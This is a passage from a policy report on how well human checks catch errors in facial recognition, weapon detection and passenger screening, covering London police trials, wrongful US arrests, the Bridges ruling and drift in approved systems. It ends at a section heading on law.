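None of these experiments took place in a video control room, though some resemble one more than others. The passport study is close to police work with face recognition because it used real photographs, commercial software and the staff who normally do the job. It was unrealistic mainly in that half of the lists contained a match. White, Dunn and colleagues mention an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, so officers at work probably miss a larger share of the matches than they did in the test. But an officer who finds a possible fraud at work can normally take longer than 18 seconds and ask a specialist.

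Commission errors should be less of a problem for bag alerts than for faces. Most bag alerts in the French trial were false, and operators who see this every day have little reason to trust the software blindly. Once they find the flagged object on the screen, they can also usually tell a bucket from a bag. The greater danger for these operators with an individual alert is the cry-wolf effect.

Omission errors probably transfer better from the flight simulator to the control room, because the operator has many other things to do and no prompt to check a camera that the system hasn't flagged. We can't infer the size of the effect from the simulator, though. Its volunteers caught almost everything without the computer and missed about 40% of the events that it failed to flag, whereas control room staff already miss a great deal without software. To measure the effect, a deployer would need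 to give comparable operators the same footage with and without the system and count the incidents each group noticed.

In the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews, participants complained that they weren't told whether their own decisions or the AI's had been right. Control room staff have the same problem with events they miss, and even years of experience can't teach them to correct mistakes they never hear about. White, Dunn and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into the lists that passport officers routinely check. This would measure officers' errors under real conditions, including the boredom and the rarity of fraud that a 40-minute experiment leaves out.

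## How do human checks work in policing and border control?

When police officers stop someone after a facial recognition match, they usually learn within minutes whether the software picked the right person. Station operators seldom get such a clear answer. In police deployments, researchers can therefore compare the software's suggestion, the officer's judgement and the person's real identity, at least for the people officers stop.

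### London's trials, match by match

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, tested live facial recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray observed the last six, in Stratford, Soho and Romford, for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019).

The software compared pictures of passers-by with watchlist pictures, gave each pair a similarity score from 0 to 1, and raised an alert at 0.55 or above. Officers in a control room looked at the two pictures and decided, on the balance of probability, whether they showed the same person. If they accepted the match, they radioed a description to colleagues nearby, who looked for the person and asked for proof of identity. Officers could scan the fingerprints of anyone who showed no document.

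The system produced 46 matches. Fussey and Murray left out three that came before a street team was ready and one repeat match of someone police had already stopped.

| What happened | Matches |
|---|---|
| Officers rejected the match | 16 |
| Officers accepted it but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, who was not the one on the watchlist | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, who was the one on the watchlist | 8 |
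| **Total** | **42** |

"On the balance of probability" means more likely than not, so officers who applied that standard well should have been right in most of their stops. They were right in 8 of 22, or 36%. Nobody checked the identity of the 16 people whose matches officers rejected. If all 16 matches were false, the officers caught 16 of 30 known or presumed errors, about half.

Officers accepted the software's first seven eligible matches, although only one was correct. They first rejected a match midway through the third test that Fussey and Murray observed, and from then on they rejected 16 of 35. Some of these later rejections were easy because the two pictures showed people of different sexes or ethnic groups. Early briefings may have encouraged officers to trust the software. Officers heard that an alert alone never proved a match, but one briefing also described the system as "100%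 effective in spotting those uploaded into the system".

For Soho and Romford, Fussey and Murray give the score of every match, and these scores distinguished correct matches from incorrect ones better than the officers did. All nine wrong stops followed scores of 0.60 or lower, while six of the eight correct matches scored 0.61 or higher. A threshold of 0.61 would have left seven eligible alerts: those six and one that officers rejected. It would also have missed two people on the watchlist. The numbers are very small, and a threshold chosen after seeing the results is likely to fit them well. Still, the results suggest that the choice of threshold may have mattered more to the people stopped by mistake than anything the officers did in the few seconds they had.

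### When a second check adds stops

In Romford, street officers carried handheld devices that received each alert at the same time as the control room. The police intended this partly as a second check, since an officer who could see the person might notice that the match was wrong. The devices also listed possible matches that scored below 0.55, so these officers saw weaker matches than the control room did.

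Street officers, who were the second check, never turned down a stop that the control room had approved, but they did stop people whom the control room had rejected or was still discussing. In the last test, they made the decisive choice at least five times and were right twice.

Suppose two reviewers each wrongly accept half of all false matches, and judge independently. If a stop requires both to agree, a quarter of false matches lead to a stop, half as many as with one reviewer. If either reviewer can order a stop, three-quarters do, 50% more than with one reviewer.

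Officers in the control room also leaned towards intervening. After disagreeing about one match, they decided to intervene whenever opinion was split. They sometimes radioed a description while still deciding, to avoid losing the person, and each time colleagues tried to stop the person. Fussey and Murray call this a "presumption to intervene".

That presumption has some merit, because the control room also doubted or rejected some correct matches. In Soho, one officer left the van to stop a man while a colleague was concluding that he looked too different in age. In Romford, a street officer stopped someone whom the control room had rejected. Without these two correct stops, the trials would have had six successes instead of eight.

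The people harmed included a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him in Romford and led him by the wrists into a side street. The control room rejected the match only after the officers had stopped him.

More time to decide would have helped. In Stratford, officers stood so close to the cameras that a matched person walked past them within seconds. Placing them further away gave the control room longer, but made it easier to lose people. Faulty equipment shortened the time further. When both the radio and the tablets failed in Soho, an officer ran after the matched person without waiting. The match was wrong, and a later review of the two pictures found important differences.

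Officers also can't tell from comparing faces that the watchlist is out of date. In Romford, the software and the officers correctly identified one man, but the courts had already dealt with his case and the police no longer wanted him.

### Fewer false alerts, the same kind of check

The Metropolitan Police now reports far fewer errors. Its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests following deployments between September 2024 and September 2025. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the system falsely flagged ten people in that year, eight of them black. Officers did not stop four of the ten. The Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports that officers spoke briefly to the other six and arrested none of them.

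If nearly all of those arrests began with an alert, false alerts made up about 1% of all alerts at most, compared with at least a third in the trials. This improvement came mainly from the system sending officers wrong matches less often, and the officers' part in it seems small. Six of the ten people wrongly flagged still had to deal with the police. The other four may have avoided a stop because an officer rejected the match or because nobody found them.

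After the Metropolitan Police won a court case in April 2026, its commissioner gave another figure for false alerts: 12 "last year" among more than three million faces, or one for every 250,000 (Metropolitan Police, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*).

A "false alert" here means that the software flagged the wrong person, so an alert can be correct even if the police did not want to arrest the person flagged. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, objects in *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Some watchlists include people whom the police want to monitor. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, officers used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. Whether the other 79 stops were justified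 depends on who belongs on the watchlist, and the officer comparing two faces does not decide that.

The number of wanted people passing the cameras also matters. In Croydon, in south London, police fixed cameras to lampposts and other street structures for six months and monitored them remotely. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports 173 arrests among more than 470,000 passers-by. London's rail police scanned over 500,000 faces in their own trial. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. With an error rate that low, officers have few false matches to correct, but the system is still of little help to them if hardly anyone on the watchlist passes the cameras.

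### Can an officer's check protect against bias?

Ten cases are too few to measure a bias in the software, even though eight black people out of ten is a striking proportion. Measuring bias would also require knowing how many black people walked past the cameras. The Court of Appeal dealt with the same gap in the evidence in 2020, after Ed Bridges, a campaigner from Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition.

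The public sector equality duty requires British public bodies to consider how their policies might discriminate. South Wales Police had never tested whether its software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The lower court found no breach, partly because nobody acted on a match until an officer had reviewed it and agreed, which the court called an important failsafe. In practice, two people had to agree, at least one of them a police officer.

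The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020) rejected that reasoning. The duty concerns what an authority finds out before and while it uses a policy, so a later check on individual matches can't fulfil it. The judges added that people make mistakes too, especially when identifying someone they have never seen before, which is why courts warn juries about such evidence. Above all, the officer's check did not address the complaint that the force had no information about possible bias in its software.

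A simple calculation supports the court. Suppose the software wrongly flags ten people from one group and two from another group of the same size. If unprejudiced officers reject half the false matches in each group, five wrong stops remain in the first group and one in the second. The officers have halved the number of wrong stops, but members of the first group are still five times as likely to face one. To reduce that ratio, officers would have to reject a larger share of the false matches in the first group, and they would need to know that the disparity existed.

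The police cited a review of 290 alerts by an officer, who found 82 correct and 208 false. Among women, 82% of the alerts were false, compared with 66% among men, and many of the women's false alerts involved two watchlist faces with such generic features that they matched easily. Of the false alerts, 98.5% concerned people whom the officer classed as "white north European". He concluded that he had seen no bias. The court answered that he knew only who had triggered alerts. To protect privacy, the system immediately deleted the data of nearly everyone else, so nobody could compare the people who triggered alerts with the rest of the crowd. Testing the software separately would have avoided the problem, but the manufacturer would not release details of its training data.

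The court held that the force had not done all it reasonably could to find out whether the software was biased, though it did not find that it was. It also ruled that the rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

### The 2026 ruling and the planned law

That second point came up again in April 2026, when the High Court considered the Metropolitan Police's revised policy. One claimant was Shaun Thompson, a community worker. In February 2024, near London Bridge, the software had matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped Thompson and asked him to prove who he was. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him.

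In the trials, identity checks on the street exposed all 14 known wrong stops, so they seem to be the most reliable human check in London. But Thompson's case shows that the person wrongly flagged has to supply the evidence that corrects the system's mistake, and that refusing can make matters worse.

In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court upheld the policy. The judges found that it set clear limits on where police could use facial recognition and whom they could look for. They refused to admit expert reports on the technology's reach and effectiveness because these did not bear on the legal question. The claimants did not bring a challenge under the equality duty, so the judgment leaves the reasoning in Bridges about human checks unchanged. Big Brother Watch, whose director was one of the claimants, has been raising money for an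 appeal.

In November 2026 the British government announced a specific law on police use of facial recognition. Under the plans in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police technologies will need independent testing for bias, and a new watchdog will be able to seek a court injunction against forces that break the rules. The testing requirement follows the reasoning in Bridges because it examines the software itself and doesn't rely on officers to correct it. A former head of counter-terrorism policing welcomed the plans, provided there was "a real police officer making the final decision". The announcement sets no standard for how well that officer must perform. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the new rules will be part of the Police Reform Bill.

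### How a lead becomes an identification

In the United States, wrongful arrests have mostly come from retrospective searches, which start from recorded footage. Police policies commonly describe the result as a lead that investigators must confirm with other evidence. Investigators have days or weeks to do this, much longer than the few seconds officers had in London. Yet police have arrested people after confirmations that added almost no new evidence.

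Robert Williams's case in Detroit shows the steps from a facial recognition search to an arrest. A thief took watches from a shop in October 2018. Police submitted a still from the shop's video, and the search produced an old driving licence photograph of Williams. A detective put that photograph into a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor. She had watched the same video but had not been in the shop during the theft, and she picked Williams. Police arrested him at home in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

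The witness recorded as confirming the software's lead had compared Williams's photograph with the same poor footage the software had used, so both were likely to make the same mistake.

Even an eyewitness may not provide independent confirmation of a facial recognition match. In 2023 a carjacking victim in Detroit picked Porcha Woodruff from a line-up after the software had suggested her. Police arrested Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, less than three weeks after the crime, and prosecutors later dropped the case. The software searches for the face that most resembles the culprit, so any innocent person it finds will be a lookalike. The victim then sees that person beside five others who may resemble the culprit much less.

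Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this weakens a line-up:

odds of guilt afterwards = odds before × (chance of being picked if guilty / chance of being picked if innocent)

If there is a 10% chance that a suspect is guilty, the value of a witness's identification depends on how often witnesses would pick an innocent suspect. Assume that a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time. In an ordinary line-up of six, a guessing witness picks an innocent suspect one time in six. A guilty suspect is then 3.6 times as likely to be picked as an innocent one, so an identification raises the chance of guilt from 10% to about 29%. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom witnesses pick half the time, a guilty suspect is only 1.2 times as likely to be picked, and the chance of guilt rises to about 12%. In both cases, the detective writes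 down the same result, that the witness identified the suspect.

A *Washington Post* investigation in January 2025 found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people suggested by facial recognition software without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. It counted at least eight wrongful arrests nationally, in which police had skipped ordinary steps such as checking an alibi. The true number may be higher, because many departments do not disclose when they have used the software.

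Sometimes an investigator is the only person who confirms a match. In a case that became public in March 2026, police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had committed bank fraud. Facial recognition software suggested Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee, and a detective judged that her features, build and hair fitted the woman in the footage. Lipps spent more than five months in jail before her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time. Evidence like those records could have contradicted the software, but a second look at her face could not, because the software had already selected faces that are hard to tell apart. Passport officers do badly with candidate lists for the same reason.

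Detroit's settlement with Williams, in June 2024, addresses this step. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely on a facial recognition result. They also may not put a person in a line-up because of a match unless they first have independent and reliable evidence that connects the person to the crime. The city agreed to train its officers and to audit earlier cases in which it had used the technology to obtain arrest warrants. The line-up rule matters most, because a ban on arrests based "solely" on a match would not have protected Williams, whom the contractor had also picked from a line-up.

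### The alert that reviewers cancelled

On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old pupil was sitting outside Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, after football practice. Omnilert's gun-detection software, which was monitoring the school's cameras, flagged the crisp packet he had been holding as a possible weapon. Omnilert's reviewers passed the image to the school district's security team, who saw there was no gun and cancelled the alert.

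The principal did not realise that they had cancelled the alert. She reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local police. Officers arrived with guns drawn, made the boy kneel, handcuffed him and searched him. They found no weapon.

The security team had enough information, judged the picture correctly and had the authority to cancel the alert, so they met most of the tests of a good human check. But their decision to cancel reached only the alert system, while the principal was already acting on the original warning. Omnilert said afterwards that the process had worked as intended, which is true if the process ends with the reviewers' decision rather than with the boy's encounter with the police.

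Sending an alert to several people at once saves time if there is a gun, but a cancellation then has to reach all of them and anyone they have since called. It would be safer to send police only after the reviewers approve an alert, though this would delay the response to a real emergency. If the district considers that delay too dangerous, it could at least require the principal to contact the security team before calling anyone, and require the team to tell the police directly when an alert is false.

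### Passenger records

Human review seems to remove many more errors in the EU's screening of air passengers. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send booking records to a special unit in each member state a day or two before departure and again when boarding closes. Software screens the records for possible links to terrorism or serious crime. A member of the unit must then review every match individually before passing it to the police, customs or another authority.

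According to the European Commission's 2020 review of the directive, in 2019 the software flagged 0.59% of the passengers whose data the units had collected. After individual review, the units passed on 0.11%, removing about four in five of those flagged.

Several conditions help the reviewers. A booking may contain little more than a name, so many matches are with a different person who has the same name, and a reviewer can often find this out by checking another record. Reviewers usually have hours to check a match. Most importantly, the traveller's journey continues as normal unless the reviewer passes the match on, so a rejected match does not delay the traveller at the border.

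The EU's Court of Justice relied on this review in June 2022, when it upheld the directive but narrowed its use in case C-817/19. The court took the large share of rejected matches as evidence that the automated screening produces many false results, and concluded that the system's suitability depends on the human review that follows. Member states must therefore give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria, and keep records of the reviews. A unit may not pass on a match unless the review gives reasonable grounds to suspect involvement in terrorism or serious crime. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion.

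The figures measure how much the reviewers removed, but not how often they were right. Some of the 480 they rejected may have deserved attention, and many of the 110 may have been innocent. Even a share as small as 0.11% would be 110,000 people in a continent-wide system covering 100 million travellers.

### What makes a check filter errors?

The cases differ less in how carefully people looked than in what they had to look at and what happened when they said no.

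| Check | Evidence besides the software's match | Effect of a "no" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| London control room | None beyond the two pictures | No stop, unless a street officer decided otherwise | 16 matches rejected, 14 wrong stops |
| London identity check | Documents or fingerprints | The stop ends | All 14 known errors found, but only after the stop |
| Line-up in the Williams case | None: the witness used the same footage | The police would have needed other evidence | Wrongful arrest |
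| School near Baltimore | A clear enough view of the object | The alert ends, but the principal's call goes ahead | Police handcuff a pupil |
| EU passenger records | Other records on the traveller | Nothing goes to the authorities | About four in five matches removed |

Much of the difference comes from whether the reviewer has new evidence. A fingerprint or a date of birth can expose a software error because it is independent of whatever caused the error, which a second opinion on the same two faces usually is not. A station operator who checks a neighbouring camera for the owner of a bag also gets new evidence, and so is more like the passenger-record reviewer than like the officers in the London van.

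Even a reviewer with fresh evidence cannot control the response if other people can act without waiting for that evidence. The passenger unit's rejection works because the match goes to no one else. In London and Baltimore, the alert had already reached people who could act on it, so the reviewers could only advise them.

London's police could have required the control room and the street officer to agree before any stop. In the last Romford test, this would have prevented three wrong stops, including the schoolboy's, because street officers would have had to wait for the control room, which rejected all three matches. It would also have let at least one wanted person walk away. A police force may reasonably accept some wrong stops to find someone dangerous, but it should set that balance openly in its rules rather than leave it to whichever officer reaches the person first.

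## How can a system change after it has been approved?

An authority approves a system as it stands on a particular day, with a specific software version, settings, data and location. All of these can change later, and so can the way people use the system.

| Change | Who makes it | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Learning in use | Nobody in particular, because the system adjusts to what it processes | The provider, if it keeps and compares earlier versions |
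| Retraining or replacement | The provider | The deployer, if the provider announces it |
| New threshold or detection zone | The deployer, sometimes through the provider | Operators, who get more or fewer alerts |
| New watchlist or data source | The deployer, or whoever supplies the records | Whoever manages the list |
| Function switched on later | The provider adds it and a user activates it | Other people only if the log records which functions staff use |
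| Altered surroundings | Builders, shopkeepers, the weather | Operators, if false alerts increase |
| Altered habits | Operators and their managers | Anyone who compares decisions over time |

### Learning and replacement

Suppose a self-learning system flags the most unusual 0.1% of what each camera films, and works out what is usual from the past month. If travellers begin leaving bags beside a new row of lockers, the system flags the first few and then stops, because such bags have become common. It still raises about as many alerts as before, so the operator has no reason to ask what it no longer flags.

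A frozen model, such as the one in the French trial, changes only when the provider delivers a new version. That version can be better on average and still treat some people worse than others. In 2021 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, updated the face-search software in the Police National Database, which UK forces share. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that tests the next year found seven times as many correct matches, but also more false positives for women than for men.

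Keeping an old version can mean missing improvements. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the database was still running version 5.5 when the supplier, Cognitec, had reached 5.9. Cognitec said the upgrades in between had significantly reduced bias.

An update also makes earlier test results less useful. Essex Police stopped using live facial recognition because of possible bias. *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that the force told Liberty Investigates it had worked with the provider to try to update the software before seeking another academic assessment. It needed one because an assessment of the old version is little evidence of how the new one performs. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports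 that the force last used the system in August 2025, but the pause became public only in March 2026, when the data protection regulator published an audit.

### A threshold raised and lowered again

In 2024, British police chiefs changed how often the national face-search tool produced wrong matches, without altering the software. Officers use the tool to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photographs, which police take when they detain people. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month.

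The Home Office had commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the tool for bias. The first draft findings date from March 2024, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026, *Police*). Wilding and Boffey report, from internal police documents they obtained, that police chiefs learned of the bias in September. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order the following month after forces complained of getting fewer leads. The public learned of the bias in December 2025.

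The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) shows how much the threshold matters. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody pictures. The database held another photograph of the volunteer in only some of the searches, so any match in the others was false.

| Threshold | Right person found, if in the database | False match, if not in the database | False match for Black women | False match for white women |
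|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the tool produced false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women, as press reports said. At 0.70 the ratio is below five, but Black women are far worse off, because most searches for a Black woman who is not in the database return someone else. The ratio therefore describes the software poorly unless it is reported with the threshold.

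The highest threshold, 0.90, removed the false matches, but at that setting the software found 99% of the Asian men in the database and only 83% of the Black men there.

The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces now use. The Home Office said that at the police setting, the tool finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, results that good required a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where at least 2.7% of searches for people not in the database produced a false match. Police searches may do worse because the police database is about 100 times larger than the test database, so it contains more lookalikes, and images from street cameras are often poor.

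It is unclear whether the forces were right to complain. The higher threshold cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, about 10,500 searches that would previously have produced a candidate would produce none. Some of those candidates must have been the right person, but nobody knows how many. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only seven correct matches in every hundred, which suggests that many of the leads the forces lost were false. However, a blurred image may give even a correct match a low score, so the police could have missed more real suspects than the test implies.

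Police investigators noticed at once when searches returned nothing, but they could not observe the bias on the other side of this trade-off. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

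The Home Office replied that a trained user and an investigating officer examine every possible match. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people officers had questioned by mistake. The Court of Appeal had already held in the Bridges case that such checks can't replace finding out whether the software is biased.

The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to investigate. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report, the inspectors found in November 2026 that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison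 software, cites the inspectors' count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned a possible match. If the 74% is comparable with the earlier 56%, the tool now returns possible matches more often than it did before police chiefs first raised the threshold. A lower threshold could explain the rise, but so could a larger database or better pictures.

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, which it says "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". Whoever chooses the threshold will again determine whether police use it at those settings.

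### More faces to match

Adding names to a watchlist has an effect similar to lowering the threshold. Each passer-by's face is compared with every face on the list, so the chance of a false match grows roughly in proportion to the list:

chance of a false match per passer-by ≈ faces on the watchlist × chance of error per comparison

Government figures in *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* cover two operations at Holyhead, a ferry port in Wales. The watchlist grew from 1,942 faces in the first operation to 4,867 in the second, less than three weeks later, while the match threshold stayed at 0.64. If one comparison in ten million produced a false match, about one passer-by in 5,100 would be falsely matched in the first operation and one in 2,100 in the second. Neither operation produced any alerts, and the first scanned only 2,038 faces, so the people running them could not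 have seen the difference.

The Police National Database has grown too. *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, by Wilding and Milmo, reported that it held more than 16 million images of arrested people, some of whom had never been charged. The 2026 inspection found that police had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. Each extra photograph makes it more likely that the software will find a lookalike, and the person pictured has no way of knowing if it does.

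### A function that arrived after the purchase

French police began buying BriefCam, an Israeli video-analysis program, in 2015, and the gendarmerie, France's other national police force, followed in 2017. Investigators used it to find moving people and vehicles in hours of recorded footage, and some thought of it as a "super video recorder". In November 2018 its maker released a version with facial recognition. No French unit had asked for this function, but every licence bought or renewed from then on included it.

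In November 2023 Disclose, an investigative news organisation, reported that the police had been using BriefCam's facial recognition illegally. The Interior Ministry ordered an inspection, and the CNIL opened its own check. *Usage de logiciels d'analyse vidéo par les services de la police* (Duthe, Girault and colleagues, 2024) gives the inspectors' findings. Staff reported a single use of facial recognition, in a criminal investigation, which did not lead the police to any suspect. The inspectors judged that use illegal but described facial recognition in BriefCam as a "false problem".

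The evidence that there was only one use is weak. The program deleted its logs after 365 days, and the logs had never recorded which functions people used, so the inspectors relied on what staff declared, largely from memory, about a five-year period. The inspectors were convinced that the staff were honest, but honest staff can still forget, and some may have left the unit.

Ordinary management failures had made the change hard to notice. Local units bought some of the licences themselves, after seeing the product at a trade fair or testing a loan copy. The units updated the software at different times, so two could both have "BriefCam" while only one had facial recognition. Nobody had assessed the software's legal status before buying it, and the ministry took eight years to settle the question. The software turned out to belong to a category that investigators may use only with a magistrate's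 authorisation. After the revelations, only one of the two forces' headquarters formally reminded its staff that facial recognition was forbidden.

Duthe and colleagues recommended legal and technical reviews before any such purchase. Those reviews would have settled the magistrate's role much sooner, but a review in 2015 or 2017 could not have examined the software's facial recognition function, which did not yet exist. In December 2024, the CNIL gave the ministry formal notice to disable the function or prevent its use.

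Britain may face a similar choice about its planned national face-matching service. Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* cites a Home Office report that describes the service as able to support checks in which an officer photographs someone on the street and searches for their face. The Home Office says it has no plans to introduce these checks nationally, but the service may already be able to support them if those plans change.

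### The same software in a different station

A system's error rate can change when its surroundings do, even if nobody touches the software, its settings or its data. This is called drift, and a simple model shows how large the effect can be.

Suppose a frozen detector gives every object a score. The scores of ordinary objects, such as attended bags and bins, follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The system raises an alert above 3.09, a level that 0.1% of ordinary objects exceed. Then the station installs new lighting, with sharper shadows, and every ordinary object scores 0.5 higher. The threshold is now only 2.59 standard deviations above the mean:

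false positive rate before = P(*Z* > 3.09) ≈ 0.10%

false positive rate after = P(*Z* > 3.09 − 0.5) = P(*Z* > 2.59) ≈ 0.48%

*Z* is a value drawn from the standard normal distribution. A small shift in the average multiplies the false alerts by nearly five because the threshold lies far out in the tail, where the curve falls steeply. If the cameras film 10,000 ordinary objects a day, operators get 48 false alerts instead of 10.

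New lighting could also lower the scores, which would be harder to notice. We assume that abandoned bags score 4 on average, with the same spread, and that the lighting affects all scores equally.

| | Original lighting | Scores rise by 0.5 | Scores fall by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts per 10,000 ordinary objects | 10 | 48 | 2 |
| Abandoned bags flagged | 82% | 92% | 66% |
| Abandoned bags missed | 18% | 8% | 34% |

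When scores rise, operators complain about the false alerts, although the detector is catching more bags. When scores fall, operators see fewer alerts, but the system misses nearly twice as many bags. A manager who watched only the number of alerts would investigate the rise in scores and welcome the fall.

The figures are only an illustration, because real scores rarely follow a bell curve and new lighting would affect some objects more than others. Rain can also change the error rate, by leaving puddles that the software mistakes for bags. A self-learning system might correct for the new lighting by adjusting what it treats as a normal score, but it could also adjust to a real increase in abandoned bags, as in the lockers example.

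### The same software in different hands

A tool's error rate also depends on what people put into it. British inspectors found that officers had searched with blurred pictures and pictures that showed several faces, which made the results less reliable. Testing the software on good photographs would not have predicted those errors.

Even with good photographs, results depend on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory calculated how often searches for people who were not in the database would return a false match at a threshold of 0.70. The rate would be 34% if the searches covered men and women from three ethnic groups equally, and 13% if they followed the mix of people whom police arrest, most of whom are white men. Black women would make up 37% of the top false matches in the first case and 9% in the second. A campaign against a particular type of crime could therefore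 alter both the error rate and the groups who bear the errors, just by changing whom the police search for.

A system can also be used more often after it is approved. Wilding and Milmo found that searches of the Police National Database had risen by 330% in one year. If everything else stayed the same, including the tool's accuracy, the number of false matches would have risen by the same percentage.

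Officers' judgement can also change as they develop automation bias or the cry-wolf effect. If a system was approved on the assumption that a careful person would review every result, this change weakens that safeguard.

### When the output becomes the input

A system sometimes helps produce the data that later changes it. The best-known research on these feedback loops concerns predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to forecast where crimes will happen so that police can patrol there. Those records depend partly on where police have already looked for crime.

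In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac applied a published algorithm from PredPol, a predictive policing company, to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. A national survey suggested that drug use was spread across the city. The algorithm would have sent patrols mostly to poorer and largely non-white districts, where police had already recorded many drug crimes. Lum and Isaac then simulated what would happen if police discovered 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. As the simulation added those discoveries to the records, the algorithm's forecasts concentrated increasingly on the same districts.

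Ensign and colleagues explained the mechanism mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but police records contain 60 crimes from one and 40 from the other. Each day the software picks one district at random, with odds that match the records. A patrol finds one crime there and adds it to the records. After 1,000 days the records will contain, on average, 660 crimes from the first district and 440 from the second. The first district's average share is still 60%, even with 1,000 new crimes on record. If the software instead always picks the district with more recorded crime, the totals will be 1,060 and 40.

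In the mathematical model, if one district really has slightly more crime, almost all patrols eventually go there. Including crimes reported by residents weakens the feedback loop but does not remove it. Ensign and colleagues proposed giving a discovered crime less weight the more likely police were to be patrolling where it happened, and showed that this lets the model learn the true crime rates.

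Later evidence is more mixed. Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a randomised trial in Los Angeles. Police patrolled areas chosen by the algorithm on some days and by human analysts on others, and the ethnic make-up of the people they arrested did not differ significantly. Although Brantingham and Mohler had helped to found PredPol, their result is still evidence against the idea that the software must bias arrests more than human planning does. But the trial concerned burglary and vehicle crime, which victims often report, and it did not test whether a bias would build up over years.

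Using only victims' reports doesn't solve the problem either. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems*, simulated this approach with data from Bogotá. The software underestimated crime in areas where victims reported a smaller share of it.

A bag detector could develop a similar loop if the provider retrained it on alerts that operators had confirmed. Bags that the detector missed would never enter the training data, so the new version would have little chance to learn from them. Face searches can create a loop without any retraining. If a false match leads to an arrest, police photograph the innocent person, and later searches can return that photograph.

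### What one operator can see

An operator would probably notice a fivefold rise in false alerts, if only because of the extra work, but smaller changes are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Suppose a control room's false alerts increase from an average of 10 a day to 12. Chance alone often moves a daily count by three, so a day with 12 is unremarkable under either average. Over 100 days, the total would be about 1,200 instead of 1,000, and chance would explain a difference of only about 30. Anyone who added up the alerts would see the increase, but an operator who handles them one at a time can dismiss each one correctly without noticing it.

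Bias is also hard to see from single cases, as it was for the South Wales officer who reviewed 290 alerts. An officer may correctly reject every false match for a Black woman and still not know that such matches are far more common for Black women than for white women. To find out, the officer would also need to know about the searches that returned nobody, and whether the person in each picture was in the database. The National Physical Laboratory could measure the difference because it knew who all 401 volunteers were and had decided which searches should find them.

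## How does the law deal with a system that changes?

Suppose the provider of a station's bag detector retrains the model on new pictures, the railway raises the threshold, and a technician turns a camera towards a new row of benches. Each change can alter what the software flags and misses, but the law treats the three differently.

Courts and legislators have tried three approaches. Some forbid software to rewrite its own rules. Others let a system change as long as people keep control of it. The third approach, used in the EU's AI Act, lets providers plan some changes in advance and requires a new assessment for others. France also put an expiry date on its trial of algorithmic surveillance, so Parliament has to decide again whether to allow the software.

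### Software that rewrites its own rules

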